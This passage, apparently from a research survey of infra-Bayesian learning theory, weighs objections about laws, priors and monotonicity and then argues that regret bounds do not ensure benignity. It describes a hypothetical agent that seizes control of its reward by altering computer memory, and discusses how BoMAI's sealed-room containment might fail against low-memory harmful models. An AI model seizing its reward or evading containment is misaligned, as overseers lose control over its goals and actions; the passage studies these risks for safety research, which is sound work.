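One possible solution is to include laws that limit how bad the rest of the world can be. Under one such law, for example, the stove burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most 5 a day. With many such laws, each with a different limit, one should come close to the truth, and the agent could no longer treat ordinary good luck as room for mistakes.

Matolcsi argues that a law of this kind is hard to write down because an average must be taken over some period of time. If the law requires, say, at least 10 good days in every 100, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad days will eventually break it, along with any similar law that uses a different fixed period.

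The alternative is to limit the average over the agent's whole life, weighted by the discount factor γ. But this law would change with γ, and learnability requires the laws to stay the same as γ approaches 1. Matolcsi illustrates the problem with a law under which the stove burns the agent for half its expected lifetime and then starts turning things into gold. However patient the agent was, it could test this law only by spending half its life touching the stove. If the number of burns were fixed, a patient enough agent could test the law in a small fraction of its life.

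Even without this difficulty, someone would have to find a class of laws small enough for an agent to use and detailed enough to cover the environments it will meet. Matolcsi doubts that theory can help much with this, since the answer depends on which environments count as realistic.

Kosoy is more optimistic and gives two reasons to expect a prior that is both rich and tractable. First, a computationally bounded version of Solomonoff's prior almost qualifies. It is intractable only because some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, and Kosoy thinks a variant might avoid this obstacle. Second, deep learning uses simple algorithms and works well in many domains, which probably has a mathematical explanation. Kosoy also suggests that agents could consider more hypotheses by representing them symbolically, as people seem to do.

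The success of deep learning is evidence that useful priors can be tractable. It is weaker evidence that an agent can learn and plan with laws, because planning against Murphy requires additional computation. Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results suggest that this computation can be intractable even for quite simple laws.

The objection to the monotonicity principle applies to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later version of the theory in which hypotheses also describe which computations the physical world carries out. Under this principle, an agent can only act as if no event had negative value, so it could not, for example, treat creating a suffering mind as worse than creating nothing. The regret bounds for bandits and Markov decision processes don't depend on this principle and allow negative rewards.

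### Reward guarantees and benignity

The main theorems of Kosoy, of Appel and Kosoy, and of Kosoy and Pathak all bound regret, which amounts to guaranteeing a minimum reward. A regret bound does not require the agent's model to be benign, which, as defined for the boxed agent BoMAI, means that the rewards the model predicts do not depend on what the agent's current actions cause outside the room.

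An agent could easily satisfy a regret bound by seizing control of its reward, and in some cases it would have to. An agent that learns a class must do well under every true law in it. Suppose one true law guarantees a reward of 0.6 per step for pleasing the operator and another guarantees 1 per step for altering the computer's memory. An agent that leaves the memory alone and earns 0.6 then has a regret of 0.4 per step under the second law. BoMAI's sealed room and short horizon protect against this, and an infra-Bayesian agent would need something similar.

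The bounds also give little protection against irreversible harm. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, a law counts as true only if it holds after every possible history. If one action can destroy a robot, every later choice earns nothing, so any true law must allow a reward of zero for every action and can guarantee no more than that. Their result for Markov decision processes avoids this problem by assuming that each episode starts afresh, with no damage carried over.

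An infra-Bayesian learner with a regret bound generally has to explore by itself. Planning for the worst case is therefore not enough to make it as cautious as the pessimistic agents that leave exploration largely to a mentor.

Laws might still be useful in a proof like BoMAI's, which assumes that the model class contains an exact model of the operator. A law could instead describe how the operator's entries become rewards and put only loose limits on what the operator enters. Such a law could be exactly true and still small enough for a real computer.

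But BoMAI's proof also relies on harmful models needing more memory than the true one, because they have to simulate the outside world during an episode. A harmful law might need very little memory, because it could leave most of the outside world unspecified, just as a benign law leaves the operator unspecified. A proof of benignity for laws would need another way to exclude such harmful laws.
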